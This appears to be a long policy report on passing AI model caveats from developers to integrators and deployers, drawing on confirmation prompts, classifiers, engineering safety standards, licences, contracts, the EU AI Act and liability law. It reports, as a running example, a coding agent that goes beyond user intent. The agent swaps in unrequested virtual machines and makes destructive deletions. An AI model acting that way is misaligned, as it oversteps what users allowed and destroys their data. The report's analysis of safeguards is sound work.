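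The testers worked in a practice environment with none of their own files at risk, so programmers at work may be more careful. Anthropic also published the result to promote an alternative, auto mode, in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe) checks each action in place of the user. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. But neither limitation easily explains the decline over a session, and that decline suggests that a product should prompt users only for the few actions that matter.

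It may also matter whether users are asked to approve whole plans or single commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of its requests to run a single command. Some surely reject plans because they want a different design, not because of safety concerns, but a person reading a plan is at least making a decision.

Confirmation prompts interrupt users, who avoid them by approving actions in advance. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. New users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and give the agent more freedom as they gain experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving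 in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. A product that relies on users' caution is therefore often relying on people who no longer see the prompts.

A developer can let integrators choose which actions require confirmation. In section 3.4 of the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI describes two layers of rules for when the model operates a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI sets a platform-level policy for high-risk actions, and the integrator can add its own confirmation policy in the developer message, the part of the prompt reserved for the company building the product. An integrator for an accounting firm might require confirmation before the model sends a payment or deletes a record, but not before it opens an invoice. OpenAI can update the platform-level policy quickly when it discovers a problem.

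This is a good way to divide the work, since OpenAI knows the model and the integrator knows which actions could hurt its customers. However, the model still has to recognise that an action falls under the policy and then stop. Without asking, Sol substituted three other virtual machines for the ones its user had named. An integrator that wants a confirmation step to work reliably should have ordinary software intercept the action, and use the policy in the prompt to make the model's questions more sensible.

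### Defaults

Users who are happy with a safe default don't have to do anything. *Framing the Default* cites a meta-analysis that found that defaults had an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, which is large for a change that leaves every option open, though it may be somewhat inflated because it comes from published studies. In an American study of retirement saving described in *Social Care Insurance*, 86% of new employees were saving a year after joining if their employer enrolled them automatically, compared with 49% if they had to sign up. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a review of 17 articles, found that changing default settings consistently changed what doctors did.

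Defaults work less well when people have a strong preference. *The limits of defaults* reports a small experiment in which children got either French fries or apple slices unless they asked to switch. Thirteen of the 15 children given apples switched, compared with one of the 15 given fries. Programmers whose agents keep stopping are more like the children given apples than new employees filling in a pension form, because they strongly prefer a different setting. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that users could not start a large task and walk away under Claude Code's original default, which asked for approval of every file change and command.

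The main difficulty with a default is therefore finding one that people will tolerate. Auto mode, which Anthropic made the default for several of its plans in August 2026, gives users fewer reasons to switch protection off. It is looser on paper than asking the user about everything, and it still lets some dangerous commands through, but it could prevent more harm if more people keep it. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users had chosen their own modes, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

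People stick with defaults partly because they take them as recommendations. That helps when the default is the sandbox, but it works against caution when an integrator turns on every new model by default, as GitHub now does, because an administrator may assume that somebody has judged the model suitable.

### Permissions and fixed limits

A permission requires the user to ask someone else for access. This suits cases where the harm would fall on colleagues or customers, because the decision isn't left to a user in a hurry. Handling requests takes the administrator's time and delays the user. To avoid repeated requests, administrators tend to grant more access than a task needs, and users may turn to a personal account with no restrictions. Putting an expiry date on each grant helps limit the excess access. To keep users from switching to personal accounts, the administrator has to answer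 requests quickly enough that switching isn't worth the trouble.

A fixed limit removes the choice, as with GitHub's rule that its cloud agent can push code only to a side branch. The "hard denies" in Claude Code's auto mode come close. They are actions the classifier should never approve, even if the user asks, such as sending a company's code or secrets to an outside site, and an organisation can add its own. But a user can still leave auto mode or run the command by hand, and a classifier can fail to recognise a forbidden action. Limits outside the agent are more reliable. If the agent's account has no rights over the backup server, the agent can't delete the backups through that account, whatever its prompt contains.

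Researchers in Philadelphia tested a near-fixed limit by giving some clinicians an alert that almost completely blocked orders combining warfarin with a particular antibiotic. Penn Medicine reports that clinicians dropped the order after 57.2% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. The university's review board stopped the trial after six months because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed, though none came to harm. A fixed limit also blocks legitimate exceptions, so it needs either a very narrow scope or a quick way to reach someone who can help. Blocking an agent from the backups is narrow enough, but blocking every deletion would interfere with programmers' routine work.

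Training a model to avoid an action fits none of these categories. Users can't switch the training off, but it only makes the action less likely, and an integrator can't inspect it. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting, but added stronger automatic checks after the deletions in July.

### How safety engineers hand over a condition

Companies that make parts for railways and cars have a similar problem, since they often can't know where a customer will install a part. They have settled on a rule about who must prove what.

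EN 50129, the European standard for electronic railway signalling, requires a safety case, which is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for its purpose. The supplier of a component includes a list of safety-related application conditions, which must hold wherever the component is installed. An axle counter, for example, works out whether a stretch of track is empty by counting wheels in and out. Its supplier might state that after a reset, staff must check that the track is clear before trains run again. The company that builds the counter into a signalling system must then either show in its own safety case that it has met this condition or carry the condition forward there to the railway operator.

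ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers parts that a supplier develops without a specific vehicle in mind, which it calls safety elements out of context. For example, a chip maker may assume that a separate circuit will restart the chip if it freezes. The chip maker documents this as an assumption of use, and whoever puts the chip in a car must establish that it is true of that car. If it is false, the engineers have to change the car's design or the part, and work out what else the change affects.

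Under this rule, OpenAI would have to write the advice to supervise Sol as a condition that somebody could meet, such as "the agent cannot delete anything outside the project folder without approval". GitHub would then have to show that Copilot meets the condition or tell each customer's administrator in writing that they are now responsible for meeting it, and a link marked "further reading" would not satisfy either requirement.

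The method is expensive because each company passes on the conditions it can't meet and adds its own, and somebody has to gather evidence for every one. Railways also have independent assessors who can object to an incomplete safety case, while a business that deploys a coding agent usually has nobody in that role.

### Ariane 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its flight, because of software that had worked well on Ariane 4. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, Lübeck and colleagues, 1996), the official inquiry report, traced the failure to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and movement.

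The unit ran an alignment routine that was useful only before lift-off. On Ariane 4, engineers let the routine continue for up to 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, so that a late pause in the countdown wouldn't force them to spend 45 minutes or more realigning. The feature had been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it so the two rockets would have the same software.

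The routine converted a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables that might overflow when converted. They protected only four, because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80% and had reasoned that the other three would stay well within range. The horizontal velocity value was one of those three. It stayed within range on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

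About 37 seconds after ignition began, the number grew too large and the backup unit shut down. The active unit, which ran identical software, shut down a fraction of a second later. The main computer then read the active unit's error data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened. The rocket turned sharply and broke apart.

Lions and colleagues praised the programme's documents for their completeness and traceability. But they found no justification in the source code for leaving the three variables unprotected, and wrote that the volume of documentation had obscured the assumption behind this choice from outside reviewers, "though not deliberately". The unit's specification did not list restrictions on its use, and they argued that a "declaration of limitation" of this kind should be mandatory for every mission-critical device.

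A declared restriction would have helped only if its reader had the right number to compare it with. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's requirements. In 1992 they decided to leave the real unit out of the full flight simulations, partly because they regarded it as already qualified. A test with the new flight path would have exposed the fault. The inquiry therefore recommended stating every restriction on use, identifying the assumptions hidden in the code and checking them against those restrictions, and including the flight path in the specifications and tests.

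The lost assumption was only part of the cause. The units shut down because their designers had planned for random hardware faults, for which switching to a backup makes sense, but a design error disables both units at once. The reuse has a close parallel in AI products. A Codex user whose full-access setting carried over from GPT-5.5 to Sol was relying on a judgement about the old model, and the software didn't prompt anyone to reconsider it.

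### Caveats that software can read

Railway and car engineers check conditions mostly by reading documents. Some AI projects aim to automate part of this checking, starting with what a product contains.

A bill of materials is a structured list of a product's components. Sheh and Geappen compare it to the ingredients on a food packet, and a model card to the nutrition label. Ingredient records make recalls possible, because a supplier that discovers contamination can alert every manufacturer that received the batch. Two established formats for software, SPDX and CycloneDX, have added fields for AI models that cover training data, origin, licences and integrity. Most caveats concern performance or intended use, which are not the main focus of either format. A group working with the US cybersecurity agency CISA is defining further fields. TAIBOM, a British project, aims to cover the whole supply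 chain, but it dealt only with single neural networks when Sheh and Geappen surveyed it in 2025. A deployer could learn from a bill of materials that its vendor's product contains Sol, but would have to find Sol's caveats elsewhere.

The Hazard-Aware System Card, which the software company Red Hat proposed in *Blueprints of Trust*, would contain the caveats. The build process would generate the card as a structured file, and a program would check that it had every required entry. A deployer could set up a release gate, a rule that blocks a launch if, for example, the card lists a hazard with no mitigation status or the guardrails have reverted to an older version.

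Each hazard would have a number such as ASH-2025-0023, modeled on the CVE numbers that security teams use to track software flaws. In Red Hat's invented example, a health chatbot gives dangerous advice when users ask about celebrity wellness trends. The company assigns the hazard a number, strengthens a guardrail, adds a line to the system prompt and publishes a new version of the card that records all three. A customer's software could detect the number and check which version the customer was running.

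No central body issues these numbers. Red Hat suggests that each company assign its own in the meantime, and accepts that this could lead to overlapping numbers and confusion about what a hazard is. A release gate also can't confirm that an entry is true, only that somebody typed "mitigated". A better gate would repeat the decoy-file test before each release and block the launch if a file disappears.

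Few organisations appear to have adopted any of this for caveats. Companies can already use the AI fields in SPDX and CycloneDX. Red Hat has published sample code and a schema for its cards, and has introduced a system card for Ask Red Hat, a chatbot for its subscribers. Red Hat said the card covers the chatbot's components, data sources and intended scope, but did not mention hazard numbers. When Red Hat made its proposal in 2025, most developers' cards were still PDFs and web pages, and the industry had no common schema.

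### Caveats that are hard to check

Some caveats would not fit into these files, however good the format. OpenAI's advice on Whisper is too open to interpretation for a program to check. An integrator can replace it with a list of forbidden uses, which software can partly enforce, but the list will miss cases that the original wording covered.

Sol's tendency to go beyond the user's intent is harder still to handle in software, because a program would have to determine what the user intended. Anthropic's classifier attempts something like this and makes mistakes. The usual alternative is to limit what the agent can affect. A sandbox stops the agent from deleting a home directory, whether or not the user wanted it deleted, but it doesn't stop the agent from rewriting the wrong file inside the project.

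A caveat about a rate poses a different problem because no single action can violate it, but a deployer can turn it into a threshold. For example, the firm in the previous section that expected two to eight severe incidents a day could pause its agent if it saw 20 in one day, which would be a strong sign that something had changed.

Among the caveats that are difficult to build into a product, those that call for human attention may be the most common. Software can make a doctor click "reviewed" but can't make the doctor read the note. Ontario's auditor recommended making that confirmation compulsory for AI scribes, but the warfarin trial by Strom and colleagues suggests that the click alone may do little. A hospital could instead measure how carefully its doctors read by planting known errors in practice notes and counting how many they catch, much as Anthropic's vendor did with dangerous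 commands.

Railway engineers allow conditions that a machine can't check. The rule about inspecting the track after a reset depends entirely on people, and the operator supports it with written procedures, training records and audits. A deployer could support the review of medical notes in the same way. That takes staff time every month, and an organisation that bought the tool to save time may not keep doing it unless someone can enforce its promise to do so.

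## Making a caveat binding by licence, contract and law

A hospital's promise that its doctors will read every AI-written note is binding only if someone can enforce it. Licences and contracts can make any caveat enforceable, but only between the people who agree to them. Laws can also bind people who haven't agreed to them, but those on AI documentation cover a limited set of systems, and the EU has postponed some of the most relevant ones.

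### Use restrictions and flow-down terms

The licence for BLOOM, a language model that the BigScience research project released in 2022, prohibits using the model "to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others" or to give medical advice. A flow-down term requires anyone who passes on BLOOM, or a model derived from it, to impose the same restrictions on the next recipient. Companies that offer models only through their own servers restrict use through usage policies, and they can close the account of anyone who breaks them.

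*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. Of the licensed models, 12.1% had licences with use restrictions and 61.5% had open-source licences. The paper describes adoption of restricted licences as increasing. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) found that they covered about 41,700 models in January 2024, or 24.0% of those with a licence. By 2025 the number had nearly doubled to about 79,000, but the share had apparently halved. The two studies may have defined restricted licences slightly differently, so the comparison is rough.

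Most of these clauses wouldn't convey a caveat about a model's faults. The 2024 study examined 77 clauses from seven licences and found that nearly all were outright prohibitions, usually of deliberate misconduct such as discrimination or disinformation. OpenAI's advice to supervise GPT-5.6 Sol is a condition on a permitted use, so a clause based on it would need different wording, such as "you may run this model with full access only on a machine with backups".

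It is now much easier to write a restriction into a licence than to find out whether anyone obeys it. The 2025 study describes a free online tool that lets people add up to 15 optional clauses to a standard set of ten, and people used it to create more than 300 licences in 14 months. A program can search public code for a model's name, but it can't easily tell whether an application using the model gives medical advice. The researchers call the tools for tracking adherence "severely lacking". They suggest hidden marks that identify a model or its output, and a public channel for complaints. Universities and small companies, which wrote many of the licences, may have no way to monitor their models. The clauses also tend to disappear when people build on a model, as the licence studies in an earlier section found.

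### Whether a court would enforce the terms

Even a developer that discovers a violation may not be able to do much about it. Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that many of these terms may be unenforceable in the United States.

They first argue that a licence depends on ownership, because it permits what the owner could otherwise prevent. But copyright may not cover a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), because courts could see them as purely functional. It probably doesn't cover the model's output either. If nobody owns the weights, a person who obtains a copy may not need permission to use it.

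The developer could fall back on contract law and argue that the user agreed to the terms. Henderson and Lemley see two difficulties. Federal copyright law overrides some claims under state law, and courts in some parts of the country won't enforce a contract that forbids copying something copyright leaves free. A contract also binds only the people who made it, so if a customer posts a model's output online, a stranger who picks it up isn't bound by the terms. Federal laws against breaking digital locks and unauthorised access to computers offer limited help.

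Developers had hardly tested these terms when Henderson and Lemley wrote. They had suspended accounts, but none had sued for damages or an injunction. People had widely used open image generators to make sexual images of others without consent, which the licences almost universally prohibit. San Francisco's city attorney, not a developer, brought the lawsuit that followed. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators decide which uses to forbid, partly because companies also use these terms to hold back competitors and chill good-faith research.

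The argument is weaker against terms between a developer and a business that pays for access, because the developer can cut off the customer without owning a copyright or going to court. The problem about copying also matters less for a term such as "a person must review every rejected application", which doesn't restrict copying. Henderson and Lemley themselves think that terms against competition would probably fare worse than terms about responsible use. And a cautious company may obey an untested term because its lawyers don't want to pay for a court case. The argument is strongest for open-weight models that have passed through several hands, which is where flow-down terms are supposed to help.

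The developer also has little reason to enforce a caveat. OpenAI would be unlikely to sue a customer who left an agent unsupervised and lost their own files. A term that requires supervision is more useful to OpenAI as a defence. The company used its terms this way in November 2025, in a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. In its response to the court, OpenAI argued, among other things, that he had broken the terms of use, which bar under-18s from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent.

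### What a customer can put in a contract

A deployer has more reason than a developer to enforce a caveat, and it can do so through its contract with the supplier. The table shows terms that a firm buying a coding agent from an integrator could request. The wording is illustrative, and a lawyer would need to adapt it.

| Term | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | The agent cannot delete anything outside the project folder unless a person approves. | If it does, the firm can claim for its loss. |
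| Notice duty | The supplier forwards every caveat it receives from the model's developer within five working days, and announces any change of model in advance. | A late notice is a breach even if nothing has gone wrong. |
| Right to stop use | The firm may suspend the agent, and its payments, until the supplier shows that the warranty holds. | The firm can act before it has suffered a loss. |
| Flow-down term | The supplier obtains the same notice duty from its own suppliers. | The supplier has less excuse for not knowing. |

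An integrator can reasonably promise that its sandbox blocks a deletion, because it built the sandbox. It would be unwise to promise that severe incidents will stay below 0.25% of tasks, since the rate depends on the customer's tasks and settings. The notice duty is the least demanding term for the supplier, which only has to forward information it already has, so it is the term a buyer is most likely to get. It would have been enough to bring Sol's caveat to a Copilot administrator's attention.

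A warranty is worth only what the supplier must pay for breaking it. Many standard contracts cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees. Under such a cap, a firm that pays $20,000 a year and loses a database worth $500,000 could win its case and recover only 4% of the loss. The right to stop use is not subject to this cap, so it may be worth more to a buyer than a warranty.

Small buyers usually have to accept the supplier's terms, but they can propose better terms that others have already drafted. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) cites model clauses that a network of public buyers drafted with the European Commission's support, and sample clauses from the Society for Computers & Law. American cities can use the GovAI Coalition's standard terms in the same way.

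### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

The AI Act makes some of these terms compulsory for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example, so an employer that uses such software will eventually be legally required to follow its caveats.

Most of those duties don't apply yet. The EU had planned to start them on 2 August 2026, but shortly before then it adopted an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation was published on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) and took effect three days later. The text from the Council of the European Union (2026) moves the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

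| Provision | What it requires | Applies to a recruitment tool from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 53 and Annex XII | The model's developer documents the model for integrators. | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 25 | Suppliers and the integrator agree in writing on the information and help the integrator will get. | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 13 | The integrator gives the employer instructions for use. | 2 December 2027 |
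| Article 26 | The employer follows the instructions. | 2 December 2027 |

The EU gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, last updated in October 2026, notes that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published.

There is also a grace period. A company that lawfully puts a recruitment tool on the market before 2 December 2027 can keep selling it afterwards without meeting the new requirements, unless its design changes significantly. Replacing the underlying model could well count as a significant change. Without such a change, an employer might buy a tool in 2029 that comes with none of the documents described below.

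### One caveat on its way to a recruiter

Suppose a developer finds that its general-purpose model scores the same CV lower in Polish than in English. An integrator builds a recruitment tool on the model, and an employer in Kraków buys the tool.

Article 53 requires the developer to give integrators enough documentation to have a good understanding of what the model can and can't do. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, such as the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, the formats it accepts and information about its training data. The list has no entry for test results, so the developer could complete every entry without mentioning the Polish CVs, although it would then struggle to show that integrators had a good understanding of the model.

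Punzi and colleagues point out that Annex XII is a reduced version of Annex XI, the fuller documentation that a developer gives only to regulators. The EU's AI Office could therefore learn more about a model's design than the company legally responsible for the recruitment tool. Developers also have some freedom to withhold trade secrets. A developer that releases its model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the Annex XII duty unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

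The Model Documentation Form, part of a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models, goes a little further. According to Punzi and colleagues, it encourages developers to record known limitations. But it largely keeps the division between what regulators receive and what integrators receive. Developers can decline to sign the code and show in another way that they comply, and signing doesn't create a legal presumption that they comply.

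Article 25 is supposed to cover what Annex XII leaves out. It requires the integrator and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the integrator needs to comply, and the July amendment extended this requirement to suppliers of AI models. The integrator could use this agreement to ask for test results by language. But the Act doesn't specify which information is necessary. The AI Office may publish template contract terms, but Punzi and colleagues note that it has not done so yet.

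The integrator may also not know whom to ask. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) describes integrators that get a model through a cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon. They have a contract with the cloud company but perhaps none with the developer that tested the model. The problem is worse if the recruitment tool is an agent that looks up a candidate's previous employers online, because the search engine then also becomes a supplier, and its owner may not know that a high-risk system is using it. A written agreement with that owner seems impractical.

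Schnurr warns that suppliers may refuse to serve high-risk customers if they expect heavy or uncertain demands for information. This is plausible, though companies that would face those demands, including Microsoft and Apple, supported the series in which his paper appeared. He recommends flexible principles with worked examples. For caveats, one example could be that the developer gives the integrator every test result relevant to the integrator's declared use.

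The law is fairly clear once the integrator knows about the Polish CVs. Article 13 requires instructions for use that cover any known or foreseeable circumstance that may affect accuracy and, when appropriate, the system's performance for specific groups of people. An integrator that left out the language finding would have trouble defending the omission. If the developer never passed the finding on, the integrator still has to test its own tool and might discover the problem. One item on a checklist that Punzi and colleagues developed with bank staff is whether the instructions cover the limits of the input data, such as the language and layout of CVs.

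The last step falls to the employer, as the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must take measures to use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. If they have reason to believe that following the instructions could still create a serious risk, they must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. Breaking these rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. These rules therefore bind deployers to caveats in the instructions, but not to caveats that appear only in a system card.

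Its effect still depends on how the instructions are worded. An employer can comply with "review rankings with care" by having someone glance at a list, whereas an inspector can check whether the employer followed a specific instruction such as "do not compare scores across languages". The Act also gives some rejected applicants a right to an explanation of the AI's role in the decision, but a recruiter who has never heard about the language problem can't include that problem in the explanation.

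### When the employer uses a general chatbot

Many employers will skip specialist tools and ask a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs. Under Article 25, an employer that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties.

The July amendment lists what the company behind the chatbot must then give the employer, including documentation, targeted technical access and information about "known limitations and failure modes", according to the European Commission's *Article 25* page. This is the closest the Act comes to an explicit duty to pass caveats on.

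However, the duty disappears if the original company has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in a usage policy may be enough, so a company can avoid handing over its other caveats by publishing this one. The exception is reasonable from the company's point of view, since it shouldn't have to support a use it has ruled out. But some employers will miss or ignore the sentence and will then be running a high-risk system with no right to learn about its faults.

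### Documentation rules in the United States

The closest American rule to Article 13 concerns hospitals. In a regulation published in January 2024, the US health department required developers of certified health record software to give users 31 "source attributes" for the predictive tools they supply, including each tool's intended use, uses to avoid, known limitations and any results from outside testing. The requirement took effect in 2025 and covered much of the information hospitals had lacked about Epic's sepsis model. If a hospital itself added a predictive tool from another company, the record software only had to provide a place for the attributes, and nobody had to fill them in.

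In December 2025 the department proposed removing the requirement as part of a wider deregulation package. A hospital that relies on the attributes should check whether the removal is final. It could also write the same 31 items into its purchasing contracts, which would keep them in force whatever the department decides.

The Office of Management and Budget sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI through memoranda. M-25-21, from April 2025, requires agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, monitor it afterwards and train the people who operate it. An agency must stop using a system that doesn't meet these minimum practices unless a senior official grants a waiver. A companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, covers contract terms, including notice before a vendor adds new AI features to a product.

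The harshest contract term comes from a July 2025 executive order on political neutrality in language models. If a vendor breaks the order's neutrality principles and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. The penalty doesn't apply to safety caveats, but an agency could use similar wording for a warranty about deleted files.

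State laws on frontier models, the most capable ones, rely on developers publishing information. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish a report on their website when they release a new frontier model. The report must include the model's intended uses and any general restrictions or conditions on use. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines using a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. They face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. These laws may not last, because an executive order in December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

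The California law would do little for Sol's users, because a tendency to delete home directories falls well short of a catastrophe. The law also doesn't require the developer to send the report to anyone. OpenAI had already published the caveat about Sol in a system card on its website, and the caveat went no further.

A different California law, the AI Transparency Act, does make companies pass an obligation on to their licensees. It requires providers of large generative AI systems to build in a hidden marker that identifies content as AI-generated. Henderson and Lemley explain that a provider that licenses its system to another company must require that company by contract to keep this function. If the provider learns that the licensee has disabled it, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. Lawmakers later moved the law's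 start date to August 2026.

Henderson and Lemley include this law among the policies that rely too much on untested licences. But the statute itself requires the licensee to stop, so the term doesn't depend entirely on copyright. A legislature could apply the same design to a serious caveat. It would work best for a safeguard that a provider can check, such as a sandbox that is on by default, because the 96 hours begin only when the provider knows about the breach.

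### Failure to warn

Even where no documentation rule applies, a developer may have to pay for the harm that a missing caveat causes. In most US states, an injured person can sue the maker of a product for failing to warn about a danger it knew or should have known about. The person must show that the warning was inadequate and that a better one would have prevented the harm. Courts consider a warning's placement as well as its wording, so a sentence on page 18 of a PDF might well count as inadequate. But a user who ignored the "Elevated Risk" label on Codex's full-access mode would struggle to prove that they would have heeded a longer warning.

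Someone who lost only files would face other obstacles. American courts generally leave purely financial losses to contract law, and they may treat lost data as a financial loss. The contract here is the developer's terms of use, which typically limit what the developer has to pay.

It has also been uncertain whether software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to go ahead in Garcia v. Character Technologies, a case about a 14-year-old who died by suicide after using the company's chatbots. She accepted that the app could be a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She also allowed a claim against Google as the alleged maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what either company should have warned about. The Raine family's lawsuit against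 OpenAI also includes a failure-to-warn claim.

### When warning the middle party is enough

A developer that sells through an integrator may have a defence, drawn from medicine, that a company selling directly to consumers lacks. Under the learned-intermediary rule, the maker of a prescription drug normally fulfils its duty by adequately warning the doctor, even if the doctor never passes the warning on to the patient. The reasoning is that the doctor chooses the treatment and can weigh the risks for that patient.

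The rule fits most medical AI poorly. A doctor knows far more about the patient than a drug company does, and is trained to understand a warning about side effects. The same doctor usually knows little about how a transcription model fails and may have no audio to check the note against. A hospital's technical staff would be better able to use the warning, but they don't treat the patient.

A related rule for suppliers of materials and components looks more relevant to AI. In Webb v. Special Electric (2016), a man who had developed cancer after handling asbestos pipes sued a company that had supplied asbestos to the pipes' manufacturer. The California Supreme Court held that a supplier can meet its duty to warn end users by warning the business that buys from it, or by selling to one that already knows the danger. The supplier must also show that it actually and reasonably relied on that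 business to warn others. Whether the reliance was reasonable depends on how serious the danger is, how likely the buyer is to pass the warning on, and how practical it would be for the supplier to warn users directly.

If a court applied this test to Sol, OpenAI could argue that GitHub is a sophisticated buyer and had access to the system card, which might satisfy the first part. The second part would be harder to satisfy, because GitHub's comparison page recommended Sol for long-running work and linked to the caveat instead of stating it. Anyone at OpenAI who read the page would have had reason to doubt that the warning was reaching programmers.

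Under this test, a developer therefore has stronger protection if it warns the integrator and pays some attention to what happens next than if it only publishes a card. But the developer doesn't have to make sure that every user gets the warning. It also has an incentive to send the integrator a very long list of dangers, since a plaintiff can always complain about one that was left off. Such a list may be legally safe but no more useful than the blanket disclaimers on Hugging Face.

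None of this is settled for AI. OpenAI offers ChatGPT directly to users, so the Raine case has no intermediary. The Garcia case came closer to having one, because another company stood between Google's technology and the user, but the settlement left open whether Google could have relied on that company to give the warnings.

Reed and colleagues propose dividing responsibility by what each company contributed, knew and could control, while the organisation using the AI remains primarily responsible. Microsoft funded their work, and keeping the main burden on users would suit a large supplier. Still, the proposal would give every company in the chain a reason to record which caveats it sent, to whom and when. An integrator that failed to pass on a warning it received, or a developer that never sent one, would bear more of the responsibility.

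Europe's new Product Liability Directive will be stricter. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. It allows people to claim for destroyed data, which could include family photos erased by an agent, but not for data they use professionally, such as Bruno Lemos's production database.

Courts applying the directive must consider a product's instructions when deciding whether it is defective. But according to the recitals, a manufacturer can't escape liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect. A company that knows its agent deletes files would be safer fixing the agent than describing the problem. The manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that arises after the sale from a software update or the lack of an update needed for safety.

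## Keeping a caveat known as staff and model versions change

A firm can build a control into its software, write it into a contract and still lose the caveat behind it. The engineer who tested the model takes another job, the developer releases a new version, and the control remains as a setting that slows people down and that nobody can explain. Researchers don't seem to have measured how fast this happens to AI caveats, but they have studied how shipyards, car suppliers and ambulance companies forget what they learned, and some of those findings apply to AI caveats too.

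### Where organisations keep what they know

In *Organizational Memory* (1991), the management scholars James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson defined organisational memory as stored information from an organisation's history that people can use in present decisions. They named five places inside an organisation that hold it: individuals' memories, the shared culture, work procedures, the structure of roles, and the physical workplace.

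One example is the rule that a person approves each deletion outside the project folder. The engineer who ran the decoy test remembers why the rule exists, and the team may have a habit of keeping agents away from live data. The release checklist has a line about the rule, which the security lead is responsible for checking. For a software team, the closest equivalent to the physical workplace is probably the screen where staff grant permissions.

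A document alone is an unreliable way to keep a caveat known, because it helps only if somebody consults it when making a decision. A programmer about to widen an agent's permissions has no reason to open last year's system card, and can't search for a warning they have never heard of. Documents also tend to preserve a rule better than the reason for it. They still matter, since a new employee may have nothing else to learn from.

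*Remembrance of Things Past?* (Martin de Holan and Phillips, 2004) draws on case studies of international business alliances to distinguish accidental from deliberate forgetting, and the loss of new knowledge from the loss of established knowledge. A firm loses new knowledge when it circulates a warning at launch but never works it into anyone's job, and established knowledge when people follow a rule for a year and then let it lapse. Building the caveat into the product can prevent the first kind of loss, while preventing the second takes reminders. Deliberate forgetting can be healthy, for instance when a firm retires the caveats of a model it no longer runs.

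Broekema (2025), in *Conceptualizing Organizational Forgetting in a Crisis Context*, adds that knowledge can disappear in one event, such as a restructuring, or gradually, as people stop understanding where a lesson came from and what it means. He thinks the danger is greatest when people must retain a lesson for a long time without using it. A warning about a rare deletion fits that description. His article is theoretical and offers no rates.

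### When nothing goes wrong

People can also stop believing a warning they still remember. Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her book on the Challenger disaster. The shuttle's designers intended that hot gas would never damage the rubber seals in its booster rockets. Engineers found damage after an early flight, worked out why it had not been dangerous, and approved the next launch. They did this repeatedly, and after each safe return they regarded a wider range of damage as normal. On Vaughan's account they were following NASA's procedures, so a firm can't guard against this just by telling staff to obey the rules.

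People who use agents can easily make the same mistake. Suppose a programmer runs GPT-5.6 Sol for 20 turns a day over 60 working days, or 1,200 turns. At the rate OpenAI measured for Sol, about 19 seriously destructive actions per 100,000 turns, the programmer has an 80% chance of seeing none. At GPT-5.5's rate, the chance is 96%. Three months without one are therefore almost worthless as evidence about which kind of model the programmer has, but they will probably feel like proof that the warning was exaggerated.

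A team of 20 such programmers would run 24,000 turns. At Sol's rate, they should expect four to five destructive actions, with a 1% chance of none. A firm that pools its records, including near misses, can learn something that none of its programmers could from their own records.

Sometimes the relaxed view is correct. If the team did run 24,000 turns without a destructive action, and its logs would have shown one, the firm would have good reason to loosen a control. The firm would need to have decided beforehand what evidence would justify the change, unlike Challenger's engineers, who had a new explanation after each flight.

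### What the shipyards forgot

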